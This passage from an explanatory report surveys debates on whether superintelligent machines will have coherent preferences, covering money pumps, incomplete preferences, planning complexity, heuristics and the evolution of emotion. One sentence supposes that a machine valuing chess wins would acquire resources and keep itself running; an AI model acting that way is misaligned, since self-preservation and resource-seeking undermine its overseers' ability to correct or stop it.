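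Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk needless losses. He traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, saying its derivation ignores completeness and continuity. One commenter replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and offered a short proof that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. They agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

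Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its current preferences make acceptable and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain how events will turn out.

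One worry is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps, so that the agent ends up acting like an econ. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. The rule can fill in some gaps when the agent meets options it had never considered, though Petersen proves a limit on how much.

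A critic answered that the agent in effect chooses a complete set of preferences at the start and then acts on them. This is a fair objection for someone trying to predict or control a machine that is already running, because they need to know what it will do next. But the argument from exploitation was supposed to show that lacking complete preferences harms a machine, and it does not harm Petersen's agent.

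Bales has doubts about Thornley's reply. He wants to predict how machines will behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for purposes of prediction, but he does not develop the point. Thornley's policy seems to answer at least the simple pump on behavioural terms too, since refusing the egg is itself behaviour. Its practical weakness is that the agent has to remember what it has turned down, which may be a lot over a long life.

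### Whether immunity is worth what it takes

The case for Bales's second premise is that much effort will go into making machines competent. Engineers will work on them, weaker machines will lose out in the market, and AI systems will help to improve later ones. If being exploitable makes a machine less competent, this effort should make machines less exploitable. Bales puts little weight on self-modification because he is unsure that machines will rewrite themselves.

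He notes that some institutions under heavy competitive pressure remain exploitable. Imagine a company board that has to choose between plans X, Y and Z:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the board's form a cycle. Many boards vote by majority anyway, and their companies survive. Democracies can have the same problem when governments with different preferences follow one another.

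The example shows that an agent can succeed without full coherence, though machines may face more danger than it suggests. A board meets only occasionally, and few outsiders know how its members rank every plan. A program that trades all day against other programs has less protection. Bales acknowledges that he has not explored how machines might exploit one another, and that some kinds of exploitation might be easier for an adversary who could read a machine's source code.

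Intelligence may also make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so its preferences can conflict in more ways.

Bales then compares the benefits of immunity with its costs. Like Bostrom, he points out that incoherence does little harm if nobody exploits it. To operate a money pump, an adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the goods. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs some of the mineral. An agent may also make a bad series of trades by chance, without any adversary, but this risk is a reason to fix only the flaws that ordinary events are likely to expose.

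Immunity to money pumps also does not protect an agent from most of what people call exploitation. A fraudster gives false information, a robber uses force, and a better-informed investor profits from knowing more about the market. All of these work on a perfectly coherent victim. A determined adversary who cannot use a money pump may simply use another method.

Designers could have used the effort spent on consistency to improve the machine's other abilities, such as detecting fraud or understanding markets. Exact consistency can also require enormous computation, although a machine might approximate it with less.

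Circular preferences also cause a problem when one machine designs another. In Bales's example, the first machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which is worse by the first machine's preferences. This raises a difficulty for Omohundro's picture of a machine that repairs its own inconsistencies, because any repair to circular preferences gives up one that the machine currently has. The example assumes that the first machine's preferences are about the outcome itself and not about which machine gets it.

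He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. The threat of exploitation still pushes a machine towards approximate coherence, most strongly in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. A trading program would probably have consistent prices for the shares it deals in every day, because rivals would quickly find and exploit any circular preferences. It would have much less reason to have consistent preferences among shares that it will never encounter. Bounded optimality implies roughly the same thing.

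### The triviality objection

Bales's third premise fails for a different reason, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Consider an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for the apple. The agent may want an apple at first, a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple again at time 3. If so, it gets what it wants at every step for a fair price, even though it looks like a clear victim of circular preferences.

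Any agent can be described as maximising expected utility if we assign positive utility to each action it takes and zero to every other action. This description doesn't help us predict what the agent will do next.

Thornley holds that an agent with gaps is not an expected utility maximiser, while Bales holds that anything can count as one. They can differ in this way because the answer depends on what counts as an outcome. No utility function describes the agent with gaps if outcomes are just eggs, albums and dollars, but some function does if an outcome can also include what the agent turned down on the way.

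So the claim that superintelligent machines will be econs needs a limit on what the utility function may range over. Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes should count as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. This suits a theory of rationality but is less useful for predicting what machines will do, because a machine might care about differences that no rational agent would. Bales suggests looking for limits by studying current AI techniques, or by arguing that capable machines will have fairly simple utility functions. The agent's probabilities need limits too, since strange enough beliefs can make any action look sensible.

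With such limits, the claim can become informative. For example, a machine that values every chess win equally, wherever and whenever it happens, would have reason to acquire resources and stay in operation to win more games. But we can predict this mostly because we know what the machine values. Bales wonders whether we might learn more from knowing a machine's goals than from the mathematics of expected utility, and recommends using several kinds of model together.

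The limits also matter to the dispute with Hoey and MacKinnon, since a BayesAct agent can be an econ that values emotional consistency. Someone who says that superintelligence will be an econ, and therefore will not need affect, has to rule out such utility functions. Money pumps give no reason to do so, because an agent that consistently values loyalty or fairness is as hard to exploit as one that values only money.

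### Does open-ended discovery require incoherence?

Nicolas Villarreal makes a more radical criticism in *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* (2025), an essay first published on the blog *Pre-History of an Encounter*. Villarreal argues that a superintelligence would have to be incoherent to make discoveries, and borrows a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable.

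Villarreal imagines an AI with three functions. One turns signals from the world into internal variables, another models how those variables relate, and a third ranks the AI's possible plans. The model can combine familiar things in ways the AI has never observed, just as a person can picture a frog in the bathroom without having seen one there. For some of these imagined situations, the AI has no evidence about which is more likely, so the same plan could rank first, fourth or tenth depending on which situation is real. Villarreal thinks averaging over the possibilities would not help, because their range and probabilities would be arbitrary too.

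The essay's main example is a scientist who searches for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, a peaceful meeting or just a Nobel Prize, and the scientist has no idea which is more likely. The scientist goes ahead for the sake of discovery. Villarreal considers this choice incoherent but not foolish, since no other strategy would clearly have been better.

Readers on the forum LessWrong mostly asked what the argument meant. One suggested defining each function's inputs and outputs. Another asked what the third function was supposed to rank, since preferences normally concern states of the world, not the data an agent has received. Villarreal answered that nobody can rank states of the world directly, only representations of them. A third reader asked whether the real obstacle was undecidability, the existence of questions that no algorithm can settle. Villarreal called that a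 related but separate problem.

The argument does not establish incoherence. A lottery ticket can also lead to very different results, but a buyer can still give it a single place in their ranking. If the scientist has no usable probabilities, they may be unable to compare the search with other projects, but that is a gap in their preferences of the kind Thornley describes, not a contradiction. If the scientist values the search for its own sake, a utility function that rewards searching describes the choice. Villarreal replies in a footnote that this last objection depends on how finely one distinguishes between choices, which leads back to the triviality problem. The essay is more persuasive as a reason to expect gaps in the preferences of an agent working at the limits of human knowledge.

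### Coherent choices and the process behind them

Even a fully coherent machine might not be denotative inside, and Bales explicitly takes no position on internal structure. A denotative agent can also be incoherent. Gustafsson's job candidate follows a rule that uses only explicit facts about rank and salary, yet it produces circular preferences. If the candidate had instead given each job a single score for how good it felt and always taken the job with the highest score, those preferences could not have been circular. The dean would have had no series of swaps to sell, and the candidate would have kept the $60, even if the feelings were a poor guide to which job was best.

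## Can more computing power replace shortcuts?

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences still has to work out which action best satisfies them. Hoey and MacKinnon argue that it cannot do this when there are many other agents unless it uses a low-dimensional summary of the social world. Their opponents expect that a machine with enough computing power would not need the summary.

### Counting the combinations

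Hoey and MacKinnon imagine a group with N types of agent, each of which can behave in N_B ways. They say that if every agent tries to model all the others and their direct dealings with one another, the number of combinations grows as the factorial of N × N_B (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N × N_B). With ten types and ten behaviours, that gives 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸. They also consider 150 types and about 500 behaviours, for which the factorial has more than 333,000 digits. The 150 comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many people one person can keep up with, not how many types there are.

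They do not derive the factorial, and it is unclear what it is meant to count. Ten types and ten behaviours make 100 pairs, and 100! is the number of ways to order those pairs. An agent does not need to list these orderings to decide how to greet a colleague.

The number of possibilities depends heavily on what is counted. If ten agents each choose one of ten behaviours at once, there are 10¹⁰ possible outcomes, which an ordinary computer can run through quickly. With 150 agents and 500 behaviours there are about 10⁴⁰⁵, which no computer could list. But affect control theory deals with events in which one actor does something to another. Ten agents and ten behaviours allow 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 such events, and 150 agents with 500 behaviours allow about 11 million. A table with nine impression scores for each of those 11 million events would hold about 100 million numbers and fit on a phone.

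The affective version needs about 2,200 numbers instead of 100 million: three scores for each of 150 identities and 500 behaviours (1,950), plus 9 × 29 = 261 for the equations that predict impressions. A powerful machine could easily store the full table, but filling it would require ratings of 11 million events, which nobody is going to collect. Researchers fitted the equations to ratings of only a few hundred. The affective version therefore seems to reduce the need for data more than the need for computing.

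The number of possible histories does grow quickly if the agent considers sequences, since three events in a row allow about 10²¹ of them. But a huge number of possibilities does not prevent good decisions. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states. The program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranked among the top three players of all time on an online platform without searching ahead.

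Later programs have done even better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes techniques that produced the first superhuman player of Barrage Stratego and the best AI players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors to play a strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, winning 189 games to 67 against one and 32 to 18 against the other.

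Each of these programs learns by playing against itself, instead of listing the possibilities, until its neural network can turn what it observes into good moves. The network is an approximation, so the programs support Hoey and MacKinnon's view that a capable agent needs to approximate, but not the view that the approximation has to be affective, since Straka and colleagues trained their program only on whether it won or lost. Social life is harder in other ways because it has no fixed rules and no agreed winner.

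### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, supports the computational argument better than the factorial does. An agent that can see the full state of the world can plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But an agent that sees only part of the state must also consider its history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

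Planning a limited number of steps ahead under partial observation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in PSPACE. So planning of this kind probably has no such method.

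Planning gets harder with a second agent. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that share a goal but see different things. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. They also proved that no polynomial-time method exists. In the worst case, any method most likely takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

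The task in their proof is hard because each agent sees only part of the problem. It uses a grid with 1,024 squares on each side and a set of tiles with rules about which may lie next to which. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without seeing the other agent's square. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents need the same correct plan for all 1,048,576 squares, although the task lasts only about 40 steps. If each could see both squares, they would only have to agree on two tiles.

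*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common set of beliefs. A channel that makes every observation public removes the extra difficulty. Emotional signals might share some observations, but agents could also do this by radio. Partial sharing may not be enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that allowing communication did not reduce the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied. Presumably, agents that can share only some of what they see still have to plan what to share.

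A shared signal can also help agents whose goals differ. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and finding one is thought to be hard even with two players. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a common signal, and no player gains by ignoring it. A traffic light, for example, saves drivers from having to work out each other's intentions, and it doesn't involve emotion. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that finding a correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial time in a one-off game, though this advantage partly disappears in games that unfold over time.

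Settling for approximate answers does not solve the problem in general, as Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij show in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They consider the task of finding the most probable explanation of some observations, such as the combination of illnesses that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. This task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one is NP-hard too, and so is finding one that reaches some fixed probability, however low. Kwisthout (2016) adds in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that approximation by random sampling is intractable in general.

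These results are a problem for an econ that has to infer what other people intend, and they are just as much a problem for BayesAct, which is itself a model of planning under partial observation. Hoey and colleagues say that BayesAct scales well because the number of states depends on the application, not on the number of emotion words. The affective layer therefore adds little computation, but the original planning problem is as hard as before. The layer can make planning easier only if social life has a structure that three dimensions can capture.

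### How far extra computing reaches

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each step and ten possible observations after each action. Looking one step further ahead then multiplies the work by about 100, as in Omohundro's formula for the cost of ideal choice. A machine with a billion times as much computing power gains

log(10⁹) / log(100) = 4.5 steps.

If the old machine could look six steps ahead, the new one can look ten steps ahead, with a little power to spare.

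Suppose both machines now use a shortcut that keeps only the ten most promising branches out of every 100. The old machine, which can examine 10¹² sequences, looks 12 steps ahead instead of six. The new one looks 21 steps ahead instead of ten. The shortcut adds six steps for the old machine and 11 for the new one, so extra computing power has made the shortcut more useful.

This does not hold for every problem. The shortcut may discard the best branch, and events 20 steps ahead may hardly matter to the present choice. If a task ends after ten steps, the new machine can search it completely and doesn't need the shortcut. Computing power can therefore replace shortcuts on small problems, but the size of problem a machine can search completely grows slowly as computing power increases. Better algorithms can do more than better hardware, because they can reduce how much each extra step multiplies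 the work. If each step only doubled the work, the same billionfold increase in computing power would let the machine search nearly 30 steps further.

### Rivals that grow too

The problem may also get harder as machines improve. Hoey and MacKinnon point out that an agent with fixed resources eventually fails to keep up with a world that grows more complex, for example as other agents join it. An agent whose resources grow has a similar difficulty if its rivals' resources also grow, because the rivals can then make more complicated plans, which gives it more to predict.

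Two equally powerful machines cannot model each other completely. Suppose each has 100 units of memory, full of incompressible information. Each would need all 100 units to describe the other, and at least 200 to describe a world containing both. Doubling both memories would double the shortfall. Simulating the other machine also fails if that machine is simulating the first, because each simulation would contain another and neither would finish.

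Perfect mutual prediction can even be contradictory. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible no matter how fast they think.

An econ can cope with this because it only has to assign probabilities. In matching pennies, it can choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, so no opponent can exploit it. In longer dealings, it can use a rough model of each rival, such as a record of how often that rival keeps its promises. So a machine among its equals will always have to simplify, but the simplified model could be entirely denotative.

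### Ways round the worst case

Complexity results usually describe the hardest problems of a given size, and those may be rare. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, point out that many NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently in practice, because real problems have more structure than the worst cases. They identify a helpful kind of structure in planning under partial observation. A problem is "decodable" if the agent can guess the hidden state from its latest observation with at least a fixed chance of being right, whatever that state is.

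One of their examples of partial observation is deciding when to feed a baby. The parents cannot see whether the baby is hungry, but they can guess from how fussy it is. If each guess independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of six guesses is right is more than 99.9%. If the parents knew which guess was right, they could forget everything before it, because only the baby's state at that moment affects what happens next.

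Dobson and colleagues' algorithm cannot identify which guess was right, so it tracks the probability that the last correct guess came one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. These few probabilities, together with the recent observations, are enough for nearly optimal planning. They summarize a long history and involve no emotion.

The algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial formula gives about 10³⁰ steps, and a typical exponential one gives about 10³⁰¹. Even 10³⁰ is far too many steps to run in practice. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) had already presented a method with this kind of growth under a stricter condition. It also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity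 theory, no method can do much better in the worst case.

Decodability depends on what the agent can observe, not on how the world changes, so an agent might also do without shortcuts by getting better observations. For example, the parents can measure how much milk the baby drinks. An observer who can read the name badge of the woman in the white coat has little need for an impression of how powerful she seems. A superintelligence might replace many shortcuts by looking more carefully or asking more questions, without much extra calculation.

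Independence is another helpful kind of structure. Suppose an agent keeps track of 150 people, each of whom is in one of ten moods. There are 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, but if the moods are independent, the agent needs only ten probabilities per person, or 1,500 in all. The problem can stay manageable even if a few people's moods affect each other. Kwisthout and colleagues note that finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable when the network of influences has "bounded tree width", which roughly means that it is close to a branching tree with few loops. Goldman and Zilberstein found methods that solve some useful problems with several agents in polynomial time.

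A problem with a short description can still be hard to solve. Twenty yes-or-no facts describe about a million situations, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that in the worst case planning time grows exponentially with the number of facts. The relationships in a group where everybody gossips about everybody else also look nothing like a tree. In such a group, an agent may well need a cruder summary of the kind Hoey and MacKinnon want.

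That summary could still be denotative, because counts can be as low-dimensional as feelings while still being facts about what happened. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) reports an experiment in which people watched when components became active and inferred which ones activated others. A model that used only simple counts matched their judgments at least as well as models that applied full Bayesian inference.

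### Can ignoring information improve accuracy?

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a rule that ignores some information can be more accurate than one that uses it all, even if gathering and processing information take no effort. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this report, that a shortcut gives up some accuracy to save effort. If they are right, a superintelligence should keep some of its heuristics however powerful it becomes.

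Their main example is "take-the-best", a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. To judge which of two cities has more people, the rule ranks the available cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, by how often each has given the right answer in the past. It starts with the most reliable cue and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. Tallying, another rule, uses all the cues but gives them equal weight, so the city with more cues in its favour wins. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, calculates the weights that best fit past cases.

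Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of the three methods on 20 data sets. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from some of the cases and then predicted the others. Regression gave the best fit to the cases it had learned from, but both simple rules predicted new cases better. Take-the-best was the most accurate overall, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

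The explanation is that prediction error has several parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average answer over many possible samples. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to another, and noise is whatever nobody could predict. To illustrate this, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial was best at predicting new observations, because more flexible curves followed accidental patterns in the sample.

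More data helps with this, but more computing power does not, because any laptop can already fit the flexible curve instantly. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. That gives 5 for the simple rule and 9 for the flexible method, so the simple rule is more accurate. If ten times as much data cuts both variances to a tenth, the errors become 4.1 and 0.9, and the flexible method is more accurate.

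Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. Ordinary regression has no prior expectations, so it takes a small sample too literally. A Bayesian method moderates the evidence with a prior, which is a set of beliefs held before seeing the sample. They built families of methods that differ only in how strong the prior is. One family is based on a method that chooses the cue weights w that minimise

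‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term is the error in predicting past outcomes, y, from the cues, X. The second penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the prior. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. As θ increases, all the weights shrink. If the learner already knows whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, the weights also become more nearly equal. In the limit, only the number of cues favoring each option matters, so the method becomes tallying. A second family of methods, whose prior reduces the influence of correlations between cues, becomes take-the-best as that prior strengthens.

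Parpart and colleagues tested these methods on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength did best on every one. They also found that the advantage of a simple rule can depend on the amount of data. In judging which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after both had learned from 20 comparisons, but lost after both had learned from 100.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that an agent with the right prior never gains by throwing information away. But the right prior is hard to find. The tests show that a prior of some intermediate strength would have worked better than either extreme, but a learner with only 10 or 20 examples may not know which strength to use. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that the intermediate methods may require too much computation for a brain, in which case heuristics could be an efficient substitute.

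One of Gigerenzer and Brighton's examples is harder to answer in this way, because the rational players do worse without having misread a small sample. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move can earn more than two perfectly rational players, as Neyman's automata can.

Apart from cases like that, Parpart and colleagues have the better argument about superintelligence, because a superintelligence could have plenty of data and the power to use it. It would still meet people it knew nothing about, and BayesAct's scores could then serve as a strong prior. For example, an observer who has never met a particular doctor can start from how people generally feel about doctors. But a machine that had read millions of descriptions of doctors could start from a much more detailed prior than BayesAct's three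 numbers.

### If feelings are only an approximation

Hoey and MacKinnon call the connotative layer a "variational" approximation to the denotative one, meaning that it replaces a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one that is reasonably close. They say agents need this approximation because the denotative layer alone cannot match the world well enough. But BayesAct gives more weight to a layer when that layer is more certain, and Hoey and MacKinnon write that when there is no uncertainty "the denotative solution takes over". So the better a machine predicts, the less it relies on its feelings. For example, the order from the woman in the white coat barely moved an observer who was already 99% sure that she was a nurse.

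Hoey and MacKinnon could reply that a superintelligence would also be better at reading emotional signals. If the variance of the impression fell from 2.0 to 0.5, the same order would multiply the odds that the woman was a doctor by about 140, and even that observer would think she was more likely a doctor than a nurse. But the feeling would then influence the judgment because it was good evidence, which an econ would use too.

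A machine among agents as capable as itself would still need some approximation. But it could learn summaries other than the three dimensions taken from surveys of people, and with enough data a richer summary would probably predict better.

The disadvantage of a richer private summary is that nobody else would be using it. If feelings are useful because they are shared, as Hoey and MacKinnon believe, a machine could have a reason to use them even when it could predict better without them.

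## What evolution and brain injury show about emotion in decisions

To explain how people came to have the shared feelings that can coordinate a group, Hoey and MacKinnon rely on the sociologist Jonathan Turner, who traces human emotion back to the apes. Brain injuries that dull a person's emotions provide evidence on whether feelings also help people choose well when they decide alone.

### From the forest canopy to the savannah

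In Hoey and MacKinnon's summary, other primates drove the early apes up into the forest canopy about 25 million years ago. Permanent groups were hard to maintain there, and the apes became promiscuous and formed no lasting bonds. About 10 million years ago, climate change forced their descendants, the early hominids, onto the savannah, where predators made it dangerous to live alone. The hominids held their groups together with an early "language" of emotional signals, which let them form larger groups and gave them a way to solve social dilemmas.

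Turner (2015), in *The Evolutionary Biology and Sociology of Social Order*, emphasises how flexible human social bonds became. Most mammals are limited to particular kinds of group and family. Humans bond through emotion instead, and under some conditions the same emotions can attach them to institutions and whole societies.

Turner gives more detail in a 2021 book, parts of which the blogger michaelgheller reproduces in *Weak Ties & Families, supercharged by emotions, big brains, language, culture*. Turner describes great apes as having weak ties. They often wander their home range alone, and they leave their mothers at puberty. Because instinct does not hold their relationships together, apes have to work at them by greeting each other, reading faces and remembering past meetings. Turner thinks this left hominids with emotional skills that selection could strengthen. Shame and guilt came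 later, and he thinks only humans have them. People who feel these emotions punish themselves for breaking a rule, so they need less punishment from others, which tends to provoke anger.

Turner believes that emotions developed before speech and large brains. The brains of australopithecines, early hominids, stayed at 400 to 500 cubic centimetres for several million years. He suggests that the little growth that occurred was mostly in the older regions beneath the cortex, and that dramatic growth began only about 700,000 years ago.

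Hoey and MacKinnon add a computational explanation. A three-dimensional forest can be in more states than flat ground, so the apes needed approximations to keep track of it, which their descendants later used for social purposes. Turner and Alexandra Maryanski also discuss the third dimension in a 2008 book, which the same blogger excerpts in *J. Turner & A. Maryanski, Origin of Societies by Natural Selection*, but they use it to explain why primates have sharp vision, flexible limbs and large brains. Monkeys also evolved in the trees, and Turner says they form strong groups, so a three-dimensional habitat alone cannot explain why apes lost their strong groups.

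### What other researchers accept and dispute

Fossils support parts of this story. The number of ape species fell over the past 20 million years as monkeys diversified, which fits the idea that monkeys displaced them. The Becoming Human web page *fossil apes* describes early apes living in the forests and woodlands of Kenya and Uganda. One of the best known, *Ekembo*, climbed cautiously on all fours along the tops of branches. But nobody can tell from an ape's bones whether it formed close social bonds, so Turner has to infer the social life of extinct apes largely from living ones.

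Other researchers describe living apes as more closely bound to one another than Turner does. According to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* (2023), all great apes cultivate "friends" as allies and supporters. Orangutans are somewhat solitary, but gorillas live in harems. The article also suggests that apes share our basic emotions of fear, anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. It distinguishes humans by how much they cooperate in finding food, raising children and teaching.

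*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes ape societies as very hierarchical, with intense rivalry over status and with coalitions that mostly maintain or change the ranking. Most known hunter-gatherer societies, by contrast, are egalitarian. The article's mathematical model supports a different explanation of the shift to egalitarianism, in which larger brains helped humans remember past events, follow conflicts and build complex coalitions. This explanation is a problem for Hoey and MacKinnon because keeping track of who helped whom is a denotative skill.

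*Theoretical and Methodological Approaches to Ecological Changes, Social Behaviour and Human Intergroup Tolerance* also presents emotion as important, but gives a later date and a different cause than Turner does. It links changes in emotion to a shift towards eating meat from about two million years ago. Stronger bonds would have helped people share food, look after each other's infants and care for the injured, as social carnivores do.

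These accounts are compatible with emotion having helped to hold human groups together. They differ over when emotion became so important and how much intelligence contributed to holding groups together. The timing hardly matters for machines, but the role of intelligence does, because a superintelligence would have plenty of it.

### From lasting to useful

Hoey and MacKinnon infer from the survival of emotional language that it is useful in human groups, and therefore that it will be useful in groups that include machines. The first step is plausible but not certain, because a trait can last because it once helped or because it comes with something else that still does. Goose bumps, for example, have survived in humans even though they do little to warm an animal without fur. Emotional expression is probably still useful, since people use it constantly and struggle to cooperate without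 it. But Turner himself writes that negative emotions often break up human families and groups. Evolution had to work with the emotions that apes already had, whereas an engineer could try to keep only the useful ones.

The second step is weaker, because emotional signals may have solved problems that machines don't have. If Turner is right that these signals came before speech, they first held together animals that could not make promises in words. Two machines can exchange exact messages, keep complete records of past dealings and perhaps inspect each other's code. Guilt is useful partly because people resent punishment, so a machine that corrected its behaviour without resentment would need guilt less.

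A better argument for emotion in mixed groups is that they already include people, who apologise, take offence and expect gratitude, whatever the evolutionary reason. A machine that joins such a group has to understand these conventions and follow them reliably, just as a driver who moves from France to Britain has to keep to the left, even though the left is no safer in itself. But the driver can do that without coming to feel that the left is the natural side, and evolution gives no reason to think that a machine could not follow emotional conventions without feeling the emotions.

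### Selection and rationality

Omohundro draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. He argues that an organism that behaves irrationally creates a niche for others that can exploit it, so natural selection makes successive generations more rational. He adds that people behave much more rationally in situations that were common in their evolutionary past than in unfamiliar ones.

The cuckoo fills a niche of this kind. It lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the other bird feeds the chick as its own. Some host species have evolved to recognise and throw out foreign eggs, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that are harder to recognise. The host is mistaken about which chicks are its own, but it consistently wants to feed its young, so its preferences aren't circular. Selection has made these hosts harder to fool, which is different from making their preferences more coherent.

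Omohundro and Turner could both be right. Selection could have made people behave more rationally in familiar dangers by giving them suitable emotions. Fear of heights, for example, keeps people away from cliff edges much as a calculation of expected utility would, but faster. An emotion that worked well on the savannah might do badly in a stock market, as Omohundro's remark about unfamiliar situations suggests.

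Omohundro's view is harder to reconcile with the evidence, mentioned by Bales, that many animals satisfy the axioms of choice better than people do. The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks this is because people respond to more of the context of a choice, attach symbolic meaning to their options, and have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a guest may take a slice of cake when two are left but politely decline the last one, which can look inconsistent to an observer who considers only whether the guest gets cake. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't has a preference about a preference.

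Emotion alone is unlikely to explain why people are less consistent than other animals, because other mammals have it too. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a review that links brain research to social theory, reports that evolution has conserved the brain circuits for emotion across mammals. The lower consistency of people is a reason to doubt that coherence simply rises with intelligence, but it does not show that a superintelligence would be inconsistent, since a superintelligence could have a utility function that included politeness.

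### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues from brain injuries that reasoning needs emotion. Some of his patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions. Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people learn to associate possible outcomes with feelings. These feelings warn them against some choices and encourage others, and people may not be conscious of them.

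Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed an experiment to investigate this, which they describe in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays a reward, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player does not know this in advance. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the penalties in the first ten cards of each deck.

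| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | five, from $150 to $350 | one of $1,250 | five of $50 | one of $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. Deck B's penalty is on the ninth card, so a player who has turned over eight is $800 ahead, compared with $250 for eight cards from deck C. Even deck A does not put a player behind until the tenth card. Anybody who starts with the bad decks is responding sensibly to the evidence, but it is difficult to switch to the good decks later.

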